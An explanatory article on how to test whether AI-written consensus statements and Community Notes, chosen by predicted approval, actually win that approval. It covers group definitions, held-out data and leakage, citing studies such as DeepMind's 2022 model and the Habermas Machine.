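# Testing whether AI-written consensus statements win the approval they are predicted to win

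## What these systems predict and what a test must show

A consensus-search system looks for wording that people who disagree can all accept. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes many candidate statements on a disputed question. The system then estimates how each person or group would rate each candidate and selects the one with the highest estimated approval. Researchers have built such systems for small groups that discuss public policy, for surveys of public opinion, and for the short notes that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts.

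The estimate is a prediction about people, so researchers can test it by showing people the chosen statement and asking what they think of it. How informative the answers are depends on who is asked, what they are asked and what the statement is compared with, and those choices depend on what the system was predicting.

### From opinions to a chosen statement

Most published designs go back to a model that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built in 2022. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues describe it in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They started from a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of four or five.

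These systems take in written opinions from a group of people, called contributors. Each contributor reads a question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads, and types a short paragraph in response. In one published example, a participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and road deaths. A third thought the limits were mostly right and liked the reductions around schools.

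The language model receives the question and the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. It samples its words partly at random, so the 16 differ. The researchers had trained it further on earlier candidates that participants rated at least 6 out of 7 for quality on average. They did not filter those examples by how much participants agreed with them, because they wanted the model to write candidates with different stances, so that there would be a choice between them.

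A separate model, the approval predictor (machine-learning papers usually call it a reward model), then takes the question, one contributor's opinion and one candidate statement, and returns a single number. A higher number means a higher predicted chance that the contributor will agree with the statement. Unlike the writing model, which uses all the opinions together, the predictor uses one at a time, so it produces 48 numbers for three contributors and 16 candidates.

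To train the predictor, Bakker and colleagues had each participant rate their agreement with six candidates on a seven-point scale. They compared the six ratings in 15 pairs, dropped ties and people whose ratings changed too much when they saw the same statements again, and trained the predictor to pick the statement in each pair that the person had rated higher. They did this twice, and the second time people rated candidates that the first predictor had picked as winners. For some candidates, they also left out up to two opinions without telling participants, so the writing model worked from three, four or five opinions and some people rated statements written without theirs.

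Next comes the aggregation rule, the formula that turns individual scores into one score for the group. If $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$, and there are $n$ people, the group's score is

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\cdots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the rule minds inequality. At $\alpha=0$ the formula is the plain mean. As $\alpha$ grows without limit it becomes the minimum, the score of the least satisfied person. (At exactly $\alpha=1$, where the exponent breaks down, the geometric mean takes its place.)

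The method of combining predicted scores can change which statement wins. Suppose candidate A has predicted scores of 7, 7 and 2 from three contributors, and candidate B has 5, 5 and 5. A wins on the mean, by 5.3 to 5, but B wins on the minimum, by 5 to 2, because the minimum counts only the least satisfied contributor. The main 2022 model used the mean.

Finally, the system selects the candidate statement with the highest group score, and the participants rate it. For the speed-limit question, the selected statement said that current limits were appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter in places such as the streets near schools, and that there should be more public education about how driving too fast affects fuel use and pollution. It included some of the reasons given by the contributor who had asked for lower limits, but not the lower limits themselves. The predictor estimates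 whether that person approves of the statement, and the person's own rating shows whether the estimate is right.

The predictor learned only which of two statements the same person prefers, so adding a constant to all of one person's scores would not affect how well it did in training. The constant would not change which statement has the highest mean score either, because every candidate's total would rise by the same amount. But it can change which person has the lowest score for a statement, and therefore which statement has the highest minimum score. Bakker and colleagues state that they assume, for simplicity, that scores are comparable between people, so any test of a system that maximises the minimum also tests that assumption.

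### Other designs

The Habermas Machine keeps the 70-billion-parameter writing model and the 16 candidates but replaces the formula with a simulated election. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller predictor, with 1.4 billion parameters, that predicts how each contributor would rank the candidates. The system combines these rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule under which near-identical candidates do not split the vote. Using rankings removes the need to compare scores between people, which avoids the problem with constants, but it also discards strength of feeling. In the invented case, two people out of three rank A above B, so A wins however much the third dislikes it. The group then ranks several statements that have each won a simulated election, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Contributors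 critique the winner, the system drafts revised statements in response, and the group ranks again. The final text is therefore chosen by real votes as well as predicted ones, so its popularity cannot be attributed to the predictor alone.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, built a system that produces a slate of statements instead of a single one. In their pilot, it produced five statements for 100 survey participants, each meant to serve a bloc of 20. The system looks for a statement whose 20th-highest predicted rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predictions, and repeats the process with the remaining participants. Each round uses the familiar procedure, in which a language model drafts statements for clusters of similar participants and the system keeps the draft with the best predicted score. Fish and colleagues prove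 that no group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below it. The proof assumes perfect predictions and a writer that always finds the best possible statement, and real language models only approximate these. Because each statement is written for one bloc, it makes little sense to fault it for failing to please the others.

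On X's Community Notes, users write notes on posts they think are misleading, other users rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 100 candidate supernotes for a post, each merging notes that users had already proposed. The system selects a random jury from people who have rated notes in the past, predicts each juror's rating, and combines the predictions with Community Notes' own scoring formula. It draws each rating at random in proportion to the predicted probabilities, because always using the most likely rating would produce too many "helpful" verdicts. Filters remove candidates that contain opinion or speculation, add links that were not in the original notes, or exceed 280 characters. The jurors need not have written any of the source notes, whereas the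 DeepMind systems predict the reactions of the people whose views they combine.

Since September 2025, X has also let automated writers propose notes on the live platform. The largest of them, X's own Community Writer, follows the same pattern in a simpler form. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Two language models each draft up to three notes on a post, a small predictor picks the best draft from each model, and further models reject notes that seem unlikely to succeed. The predictor was trained on the tags and final verdicts that past notes received. It gives one forecast for the crowd as a whole, so there are no individual scores to aggregate.

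By contrast, the automated writer in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) drafts a single note and submits it if it passes a few checks. One check uses the same small predictor, but only as a filter. The writer ran on the platform for three months, and the ratings of its notes are good evidence about AI-written notes. They provide almost no evidence about choosing among candidates by predicted approval, because the writer never makes that choice.

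"Approval" does not mean the same thing in all of these systems.

| System | What the predictor receives about each person | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2022 model | One written opinion | Which of two statements the person agrees with more |
| Habermas Machine | One written opinion, later a critique as well | How the person would rank the statements by agreement |
| Generative social choice | Survey answers and ratings of example statements | How well a statement captures the person's view, from 0 to 6 |
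| Supernotes | Two numbers computed from past ratings | Whether the person finds a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful |
| Community Writer (choice of draft) | Nothing | Whether raters in general will find a note helpful |

A committed supporter of a politician may dislike what a note correcting the politician implies and still find the note helpful. Someone else may agree with every word of a statement on abortion but feel that it omits the most important part of their view. Success on one row of the table therefore doesn't count as success on another, and a test has to ask people the same question the predictor was trained or prompted to answer.

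### Shared authors

Favourable results from these systems are not fully independent confirmations of one idea, because the papers share authors. Michiel Bakker worked on the 2022 DeepMind model, the Habermas Machine, Supernotes and the 2026 field study of AI-written notes. Seven of the eleven people who wrote the 2022 paper also worked on the Habermas Machine. Generative social choice comes from another group, although David Parkes worked on both it and the Habermas Machine. Jay Baxter, who works on Community Notes at X, co-wrote Supernotes and the Community Writer paper, in which X's team evaluates its own product.

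Overlap like this is common in a young field and is no reason to distrust any particular number. But a flaw in a shared method (how to word the rating question, whom to recruit, what to compare with) could appear in several papers at once and look like replication. The risk is lower for Supernotes, which used American participants and a predictor trained on millions of public ratings, so little of its data overlaps with DeepMind's. Li and Bakker also took their ratings from X's public releases, which anyone can analyse again. Few tests have been run from the start by a team with no stake in any of the systems.

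### Four claims and the evidence for each

Someone who reports that an AI system "finds statements people agree on" may be making any of four claims: that the approval predictor is accurate, that people approve of the chosen statement, that people on each side of a dispute approve of it, or that it beats what people would have written themselves. Reports often shift from one claim to another. In their abstract, Bakker and colleagues list together three comparisons that bear on different claims: wins over prompted language models, over a version of their own system without the final ranking, and over opinions written by people.

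Testing accuracy means comparing each person's predicted rating with their actual rating. The test has to use held-out raters, people whose ratings did not train the predictor, because a model can fit the people it learned from and fail on everyone else. In the strict sense, "held-out" also means that the system has not seen these people's opinions. This is a practical problem for the DeepMind designs, whose predictors need a written opinion to make a prediction. The solution is to show the rater's opinion to the predictor but not to the model that writes the statements.

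A tester also has to decide what counts as accurate. A predictor can rank two statements correctly for a given person without correctly forecasting that the person will give one of them a 6. The 2022 predictor was trained only to rank. Good average accuracy across ordinary candidates also may not carry over to the winners. A system that takes the top prediction out of 100 will tend to pick a candidate that the predictor has overrated, so the test has to include the statements the system chose.

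Even a perfect predictor does not guarantee approval, because if all 16 candidates are bad, it can only pick the least bad one. To show that people approve of the chosen statement, a study must collect their real ratings of it and report how many agree and how strongly. A win rate, the share of comparisons in which one kind of statement is rated above another, is not enough, because one kind can win nine comparisons out of ten even when most people reject both.

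Who rates the statement matters just as much, and the right raters depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is that five people in a discussion found wording they could all accept, those five should rate it. A claim that the public would accept the statement requires ratings from members of the public who had no part in producing it, because contributors may rate a text more highly when they recognise their own sentences in it.

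A statement with little content can also win high approval easily. "Road safety is important" would do well with all three contributors to the speed-limit question but help none of them. Fish and colleagues worried about this when they designed their slate. They argue that if they had let a person's representation be spread over several statements, the slate would have filled with vague, inoffensive ones. Studies therefore need to report some measure of content alongside approval. High approval also doesn't show that the prediction helped, since a good writing model might have pleased people with its first draft. To credit the selection step, which chooses among candidates by predicted approval, a study needs an ablation, a comparison with the same system without that step.

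Approval across groups is a stronger claim than high approval overall. It means approval by members of each of several groups that usually disagree. Suppose 70 of 100 raters are on one side of an issue and 30 are on the other. A statement approved by 90% of the larger side and 20% of the smaller wins 69 raters, while one approved by 65% of each side wins 65. Most people would say that only the second expresses common ground, even though the first has more approval overall. Evidence of cross-group approval therefore has to include a separate figure for each group. Researchers also have to fix the divide, the line along which they sort people into groups, before they look at the ratings. Otherwise they can try party, age, region and past behaviour until they find a division on which the statement does well.

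The minimum rating within a discussion group of five is a weaker measure of the same thing. It reflects only the least satisfied person, who may be dissatisfied for reasons unrelated to any larger dispute, and it shows no division if the group agreed from the start.

Whether AI statements beat human writing depends almost entirely on who the human writers were and what they were trying to do. Bakker and colleagues compared AI statements with participants' own opinions, which nobody had written with consensus in mind. Tessler and colleagues used statements by members of the public whom they had trained as mediators and offered a bonus for winning. De and colleagues used the best note that users had so far proposed, on posts where no note had yet gathered enough support for X to display it. Each comparison is fair but addresses a different question. A direct test would give human writers the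 same material and aim as the AI, with enough time and reason to try, and would then have raters judge both texts without knowing which was which.

Fish and colleagues evaluated their statement writer by comparing its statements with ones the participants had written. The participants never saw the generated statements, so the researchers, as they acknowledge, scored both sets with their own predictor. The comparison can therefore be no more reliable than that predictor, however large the margin.

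## Defining the groups that must agree

The same ratings can show that a statement has or lacks cross-group approval, depending on how the tester groups the raters. Suppose 100 people, 70 from one party and 30 from the other, rate two statements. In the larger party, 63 people approve of statement A and 49 approve of statement B. In the smaller party, 12 approve of A and 20 approve of B. A has more approval overall (75 people against 69), but B has more approval in the smaller party (67% against 40%), which is the less favourable party for both statements.

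Splitting the same 100 people by age, into a younger and an older half, reverses the ranking even though the ratings are unchanged.

| Group | Approve of A | Approve of B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (100) | 75 | 69 |
| Larger party (70) | 63 (90%) | 49 (70%) |
| Smaller party (30) | 12 (40%) | 20 (67%) |
| Younger half (50) | 38 (76%) | 45 (90%) |
| Older half (50) | 37 (74%) | 24 (48%) |

If each statement is judged by its approval in the party that likes it less, B wins by 67% to 40%. If it is judged by the age group that likes it less, A wins by 74% to 48%. Someone promoting either statement could publish only the split that favours it, without falsifying anything. Which split matters depends on who is in dispute over the issue, and that can't be determined from the ratings of A and B.

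Testers divide people in four main ways: by their stance on the question, by the party or demographic group they declare, by clusters in their past votes, or by a viewpoint score that a model estimates from their past ratings.

### Stance on the question

The most direct method is to ask people which side they are on. Bakker and colleagues did so before participants wrote their opinions or saw any candidate. Each person rated a position statement, which is the debate question turned into a claim, such as "The government should increase taxes on the rich." Ratings above the midpoint of the seven-point scale counted as agreement and ratings below it as disagreement. The researchers dropped neutral answers, about 5% of the total. If $a$ people in a group agree and $d$ disagree, the group's internal agreement is

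$$\frac{|a-d|}{a+d}$$

The score is 1 when everyone is on the same side and 0 when the group splits evenly. Four against one gives 0.6, and three against two gives 0.2. Bakker and colleagues called a question divisive for a group whenever the score fell below 1, which means whenever the group had at least one dissenter. By that definition, 50.6% of cases were divisive on topics like those in the training data, and 37.1% on new topics. (A case is one group discussing one question.)

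These two percentages are not directly comparable, because the groups had five members on the familiar topics and four on the new ones, and a larger group is more likely to include a dissenter. If 87% of the population took the same side on every question, random groups of five would include a dissenter about 50% of the time and groups of four about 43% of the time. Group size alone could therefore explain around half of the gap.

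By the same arithmetic, a question that splits the population 87 to 13 would count as divisive in half of all five-person groups, because they would include people on both sides. Few people would call that split a social divide. A lone dissenter may belong to a large bloc that happened to have only one member in the group, or may hold an unusual view, and it is impossible to tell which from one small group.

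In one published example, four participants considered a ban on smoking in the home. Three opposed it, and the fourth supported it because smoking puts pressure on the health service. The system wrote a statement against the ban, arguing that the home is a private space. Two opponents strongly agreed with the statement, the third somewhat agreed, and the supporter of the ban somewhat disagreed. The average rating was high, at 5.5 out of 7, although the statement only expressed the majority's position.

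The Habermas Machine experiments began with more disagreement. Tessler and colleagues report that 803 of 1,047 rounds (77%) started with people on both sides, and that the minority averaged 29% of the group, or between one and two people in five. These groups provide a better test than near-unanimous ones, but a three-to-two split among five people is still weak evidence about how the public divides.

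Pooling the people on each side across many groups would make the measure better reflect a social divide. The virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues ran would allow this, because its 200 participants all discussed the same nine questions. Before the discussion, 39% of them supported making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK, so both sides were large enough for separate approval figures. But each group received its own statements, so the pooled figures would show how well the system does with each side, not how popular any single statement is.

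People on the same side of an issue can also have different reasons. In the smoking example, the opponent who agreed only "somewhat" with the statement had objected that a ban would be impossible to police, while the two who strongly agreed had objected to the state interfering in the home, which was the reason the statement gave. A test that sorts people only into "for" and "against" would miss that difference.

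Testers have to record each participant's stance before anyone reads the other opinions or the candidate statements, because discussion changes it. In one of Tessler and colleagues' cohorts, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% over the session. If testers asked afterwards, they would count persuaded dissenters in the majority. The minority would then consist mostly of unpersuaded people, so its approval would look lower than it was. Some groups that began divided would also look united.

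### Declared party and demographics

Groups defined by stance apply to only one question at a time. Party, religion and nationality divide people on many questions, so approval across these groups is more informative about divisions that exist outside the study. These groups are also easy to reproduce, because another team can recruit new people with the same labels.

For *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and Irwin held large online dialogues with members of the US public, looked for points of consensus, and had a language model turn these into guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Experts and the public then helped revise the text. Overall support in the final votes ranged from 75% to 81%. When the researchers split participants by age, gender, religion, race, education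 and party, support in the least supportive group was 70% to 75%.

Publishing six splits makes it much harder to pick a flattering one. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a text with 75% support in every party and every age band can still be unpopular with, say, the younger members of one party. Since people revised these guidelines during the process, the figures are evidence about the process as a whole and provide little evidence about choosing AI-written candidates by predicted approval.

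The divide in a later project was national. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. They scored each statement by its approval on the least favourable side:

$$a_{\min}(s)=\min_{G} a(s,G)$$

where $a(s,G)$ is the share of people in group $G$ who agree with statement $s$. The measure gives every side the same weight however many people attend from it, which mattered because the organisers expected unequal numbers and did not want to turn anyone away.

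The organisers counted three groups rather than two: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either Israelis or Palestinians. This made the test stricter. A group's approval is an average of its parts, so dividing it in two can lower the lowest approval among the groups or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

The project chose these sides early, before holding a separate dialogue with each and then bringing them together. About 120 people took part in the joint phase and voted on the final statements, and the count included no predicted votes. Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90% approval on every side. Among five messages to residents of the region, the lowest approval was 84%, for a call to end occupation and settlement expansion.

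These figures are high for such difficult subjects, partly because of who took part. The participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to join, and they voted on statements distilled from their own dialogue. Konya and colleagues warn that the results do not represent the wider Israeli and Palestinian populations. The three sides averaged only about 40 people each, so one person could change a side's figure by two or three percentage points.

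The more demographic groups that must all approve a statement, the more likely it is that an error in one group's result will exclude it. The peacebuilding team saw this problem when choosing which of the participants' own statements to develop. One low and possibly wrong prediction for a single subgroup could exclude a statement that bridged the division that mattered, so the team added a second route into the shortlist, which used an inferred viewpoint score. Chance causes a similar problem with real votes. If a statement truly has 75% approval in every group and a tester splits the raters into twenty groups of 15, the lowest group will show about 53% approval on average.

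Declared party labels also hide disagreement inside a party, and on many local questions party may hardly matter. But the labels change slowly, so a tester can ask for them at the end of a survey, which avoids reminding people of their party just before they rate the statements. The tester still has to decide to compare parties before anyone looks at the ratings.

### Clusters of past votes

Sometimes nobody knows in advance what the sides are. A town's argument over parking might set cyclists against shopkeepers, with supporters of both political parties on each side. Polis, an online consultation tool where participants vote on short statements, infers the sides from the votes. According to *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), Polis reduces the table of votes to a few dimensions, groups people who vote alike, and promotes statements that win agreement across the groups.

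Grouping people by how they vote can find a divide that no questionnaire covered, and it requires no personal information. But the clusters have no labels to recruit by, so a tester who wants to repeat the study with new people must first have them vote on enough of the old statements to place them in a cluster.

A clustering method will also usually return clusters whether or not distinct camps exist. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analyzed 212.9 million ratings from Community Notes. Among people who had rated at least 50 notes, they found two separate camps on a dimension they interpreted as left versus right, but a continuous spread on a second dimension, which they interpreted as trust in institutions. Any border drawn across that spread would put people with nearly identical views on opposite sides, and agreement between those people would be unremarkable.

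The tester should cluster voters by their votes on other statements, cast before the test. If the clustering includes votes on the tested statements, the approval being measured partly determines the groups. The tester also has to fix the number of clusters beforehand, because the same statement can have a very different minimum score with two clusters than with five.

### A viewpoint score inferred from ratings

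Community Notes does without borders. Its algorithm gives each rater a position on a continuous line, estimated from how that person has rated notes in the past. Wojcik and colleagues set out the model when the programme was still called Birdwatch:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. (The option "somewhat helpful", added later, counts as 0.5.) The term $\mu$ is the overall mean, roughly how often people rate notes helpful. The rater intercept $i_u$ is high for lenient raters. The rater factor $f_u$ and the note factor $f_n$ are positions on the viewpoint line, and their product is positive when they are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept $i_n$ is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint,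 and the algorithm uses it as the note's score.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the overall mean is 0.4 and two raters of average leniency have factors of +0.8 and −0.8. Note P has an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 0.5, so its predicted ratings are 0.9 from the first rater and 0.1 from the second. Note Q has an intercept of 0.4 and a factor of 0, so its predicted rating from both is 0.8. If nine in ten of P's raters are like the first rater, P's plain average is 0.82, slightly higher than Q's, but ranking by intercept puts Q far ahead.

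The intercept works this way because of how the algorithm fits the numbers. It looks for the values that minimise

$$E+0.15\,I+0.03\,F$$

where $E$ adds up the squared prediction errors over all observed ratings, $I$ the squares of $\mu$ and the intercepts, and $F$ the squares of the factors. The last two terms are a penalty on large values, and Wojcik and colleagues made it five times heavier for intercepts than for factors. When a note's approval comes from one side, the cheapest way to fit it is to move the note's factor towards that side. When raters at +0.8 and −0.8 both like a note, no factor can account for it, since any value that raises one prediction lowers the other. Only a higher intercept fits both ratings. A high note intercept is therefore a sign of approval from people with different viewpoints.

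In the 2022 version, X (then Twitter) showed a note if its intercept reached 0.40, and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives the same threshold. The current system also uses other models and conditions. Andreou and Sirivianos mention a requirement that a note's factor stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

A high intercept still doesn't mean equal approval. If a note has an intercept of 0.4 and a factor of 0.4, it meets both conditions, yet the model predicts the top rating from one of the invented raters and only 0.48 from the other. Wojcik and colleagues checked the score against declared party by surveying Twitter users who were not in the programme. In April 2022, 64% of respondents said the notes the algorithm scored highly were helpful. Nearly 80% of Democrats said so, but only close to half of Republicans. In an earlier wave, the algorithm's choices had beaten simpler selection methods by about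 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. The algorithm thus helped most among Republicans but still left a gap of around 30 points between the parties, which a tester who reported only the intercept would have missed.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the penalty pulls a new rater's factor towards zero, so new raters look neutral until they have rated enough notes. A recruited panel of committed partisans with no rating history would therefore look neutral at first, and its one-sided approval could raise the intercept.

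De and colleagues divided participants in two ways in their test of supernotes. They set quotas so that half of the 42 participants said they leaned left and half right. They also had everyone rate ten existing notes on US politics that had sharply divided earlier raters, and used those ratings to help place each participant on the viewpoint line. They then rightly held these positions fixed while scoring the supernotes, so nobody's rating of a supernote affected their own position. But ten ratings is a short history, even with well-chosen notes, and Andreou and Sirivianos could distinguish two camps only among much more active raters.

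A single dimension may also be too simple. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second reduced the error on ratings not used to fit the model only from 0.076 to 0.073, and they kept to one. With far more data, Andreou and Sirivianos found a larger gain from a second dimension. The typical error fell from 0.377 with no dimensions to 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two, and a third barely changed it.

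To check that the second factor reflected more than which topics people rate, the researchers removed all notes on COVID and Ukraine, estimated people's positions from eight other topics, and then predicted how those people rated the removed notes. Positions on the second factor improved these predictions more than positions on the first did. There is less support for calling the second factor "trust in institutions". That name is based on which topics lie furthest out on the factor, and the version of the factor recovered in this check correlated only weakly (0.26) with the one that was named.

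Testers risk missing that a note can unite left and right and still divide people in another way. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely split raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on a second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. These divisive notes had low intercepts whether the model used one dimension or two, so adding a dimension would not by itself have got them published. It would have shown that people at one end of that dimension found them helpful, whereas a one-dimensional model shows only weak appeal. The second dimension matters much more on some topics than on others. Notes on immigration, elections and guns vary almost entirely along the political dimension, while notes on Ukraine and on Israel and Gaza vary about as much along the second.

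An inferred score is based on what people do, whatever they call themselves, and it lets researchers compare how raters with different viewpoints receive AI-written notes on the live platform. But the line describes disagreement among people who choose to rate notes, and most of them found those notes while browsing posts they would have seen anyway. Someone testing a statement on housing policy would need evidence that the same line divides people on housing.

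### Committing to a divide

Researchers can use data to choose which groups to compare, as long as the data come from separate ratings, so that the final results don't influence the choice. Wojcik and colleagues ran a pilot before their main surveys and found that responses to notes differed more by politics than by age, gender or race. Declared party also explained the responses better than people's own placement on an ideological scale, so they made party the main comparison.

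Naming the divide is not enough, because the details leave plenty of freedom. Moving an age boundary from 40 to 50 changes both groups. Dropping neutral answers, as Bakker and colleagues did, can turn a group of five into a group of four. The tester also has to say in advance whether the verdict will rest on the total, the mean or the least favourable group, since A and B change places on that choice alone. (In small groups it may matter less: choosing candidates by predicted mean or predicted minimum made no reliable difference to the ratings that Bakker and colleagues collected.)

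If a pilot on other statements had shown that the two parties were far apart on the issue and the two age groups were close together, party would be the main test. B would win that test by 67% to 40%. The results should still include the age figures, because fewer than half of the older people approve of B.

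## Choosing what to hold out

A system that has already processed the answers to a test can do well without being able to predict anything new. Testers prevent this by withholding some material from the system until the test. They can hold out individual ratings, questions, whole topics, later time periods, people, or people's written opinions. Each choice supports a different claim, and a system that passes one test can fail another.

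### Individual ratings

The easiest thing to hold out is a single rating. In a survey by Fish and colleagues, all 100 participants rated five example statements about abortion. The researchers gave the predictor a participant's survey answers and ratings of four statements, and had it predict the fifth rating. Across 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

Withholding the rating stops the predictor from repeating it. The test shows whether the predictor can use its information about a person to predict their rating of one more statement on the same question. The test provides no evidence about other questions or about people who have not rated any statements.

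A predictor can still learn the answer to a test question from related ratings in its training data. Suppose a tester took the pairs of statements used to train the 2022 DeepMind predictor and split one participant's pairs at random between training and test. If the training pairs showed that the participant preferred A to B and B to C, it would follow that they preferred A to C. Participants also rated every statement twice, and the other members of their group rated the same texts. It is therefore safest to hold out everything from a group's session together.

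### Questions and topics

A system might do well on a question because it was trained on earlier opinions and ratings on that question. To rule this out, Bakker and colleagues tested their 2022 model only on questions they had kept out of training.

The researchers began with 152 handwritten questions, showed a language model ten at a time, and had it write new ones until they had 3,500. They removed unsuitable questions by hand, which left 2,922. They used software to convert each question into 512 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings had similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm to sort them into 110 topics, though the paper's appendix says 125. One topic had 25 questions on food taxes, including whether to tax junk food and whether to remove all tax on groceries.

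The researchers used 2,320 questions for training. They held out 300 questions from the same topics and 302 from topics they had excluded from training.

The 300 familiar-topic questions test whether the system can handle new wording and new proposals within a subject. But a system trained on opinions about junk food could do well on a question about sugary drinks because it has already learned what British participants tend to think about taxing food. Holding out the whole topic prevents that. The 2022 model's lead over the models it was compared with was about as large on unseen topics as on familiar ones, which is good evidence that it had not just learned popular positions on particular issues.

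The unseen topics are new only in a limited sense, though. The same language model wrote all the questions from the same 152 seeds, and all the questions concern British public policy. The researchers also tried 1,000 random ways of dividing the topics and kept the one in which the two sets were most similarly spread out. This makes the comparison fair, but the unseen topics are therefore no more unusual than the familiar ones. The researchers had also removed questions that seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, so the results do not cover some of the disputes where common ground is hardest to find. Finally, the topics were new only to the later training, because the underlying language model had already learned from a large body of general text that probably included arguments about most of these issues.

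Tessler and colleagues used the same approach for the Habermas Machine, holding out 12 of 105 topics. A council that plans to use such a system on a different issue every month needs evidence from held-out topics. If the council will ask about the same few issues repeatedly, holding out individual questions may be enough.

### Later time periods

The subjects of Community Notes change with the news. One event can prompt many similar notes within a few days, so a random split would put near-copies of the same note in both the training and test sets. The predictor would then seem more accurate than it would be on next month's events.

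To avoid this, De and colleagues sorted 2.1 million ratings by date. They trained their predictor on the earliest 80%, used the next 10% for validation, and tested it on the last 10%. They adjusted the predictor one setting at a time until its validation results stopped improving, so those results make it look slightly better than it is. They did not use the last 10% to choose settings.

Splitting by date leaves two other leaks. One comes from notes written near the end of the training period, which may continue to collect ratings during validation. If the predictor has trained on a note's early ratings, it has already learned whether people liked that text. The researchers therefore removed a note from the later period if its ratings crossed a boundary between periods.

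The other leak comes from the two numbers the predictor uses to represent each rater's leniency and viewpoint. If these were calculated from a rater's whole history, they would reflect ratings made after the forecast. The researchers used only ratings up to the end of the relevant period, but if that means the end of the test period, a rater's numbers still depend partly on the ratings they help to predict. This could matter for someone with ten ratings, though it hardly matters for someone with thousands. A stricter test would use only ratings made before the test period began.

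The researchers applied a similar cut-off when they tested supernotes on people. The posts were at most a month old, and for each one the system could use only the notes and ratings that existed one hour after users had proposed a third note. This resembles real use, in which nobody knows how later raters will respond.

They also used the predictor to choose the posts. They included a post only if its supernote had a predicted score above 0.4, the threshold for publication, and higher than that of the best existing note. That is reasonable if the system would only publish notes that pass the same check. But it means the experiment measures how people respond to notes predicted to succeed, and doesn't estimate how often the system would produce such notes.

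### New people

People differ in how they use a rating scale. Some rarely go above "somewhat agree", while others strongly agree with almost anything reasonable. A predictor trained on someone's ratings can learn these habits and predict that person's ratings well even if it has learned little about their views. Holding out all of some people's ratings prevents this and tests whether the predictor works for people who are not in the training data.

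Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for every session, 1,524 for training and 1,687 for evaluation. Both of their tests, one with new questions on familiar topics and one with unseen topics, therefore used new people as well. Removing inconsistent raters left 69% of the evaluation group, so the results apply to new people who rate consistently, and probably less well to people with weak or changeable views.

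The historical test of the Supernotes predictor did not separate people in this way. The same person could rate notes in both the training and test periods, so the test mainly shows that the predictor works on new notes. Evidence about new raters comes from the experiment with 42 recruits, who supplied none of the training ratings.

### Contributors and outsiders

The new participants in the DeepMind experiments were new to the predictor, but most had contributed to the statements they rated.

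Tessler and colleagues also collected approval ratings from group members, including in the virtual citizens' assembly, whose participants were representative of the UK population on several demographic measures. The researchers recruited 155 outsiders for another experiment, but these people judged the texts on qualities such as clarity and informativeness, not on whether they agreed with them.

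A good result in these tests shows that the people consulted approved of the statement, but not that the wider public would, even if those consulted are a representative sample.

The most obvious reason is that the system has the contributors' opinions and selects the statement it predicts they will like, but it has no such information about anyone else. A small group may also include nobody who holds a view that is common among the public. If 20% of the public holds some position, about a third of randomly chosen groups of five will include nobody who holds it ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). In the speed-limit example, none of the three contributors wanted higher limits, so the statement could please all of them without offering anything to drivers who did.

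Taking part may also raise approval. In the 2022 study, participants read in the instructions that an algorithm would combine everyone's opinions, then waited up to two minutes for it to finish. They could see their own opinion on the screen while they rated each statement. Someone who has made this effort may look for their own view in the statement and give it the benefit of the doubt, which a member of the public who comes across the same statement has no reason to do.

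This is a problem when someone presents the result as evidence that the system can find wording the country would accept. It isn't a flaw if the aim is only to help the group agree.

### Leaving out opinions and critiques

The 2022 study partly tests how much contributing matters. Bakker and colleagues silently left one or two of the group's five opinions out of some statements. For each of these statements, they subtracted the median agreement of the people left out from the median agreement of those included.

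On average, the people left out rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than the others did on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated the statements' quality only 0.10 points lower (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.25), which is compatible with no difference. The difference between these two gaps was statistically significant. The people left out seem to have found the statements about as well written as the others did, but further from their own views.

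This shows that the system does more than produce pleasant text that would suit any group equally well. It also suggests that much of the approval does not depend on a person's own contribution. If contributors typically rated a statement 5.5, a gap of 0.47 would put the people left out at about 5.0, which is still "somewhat agree".

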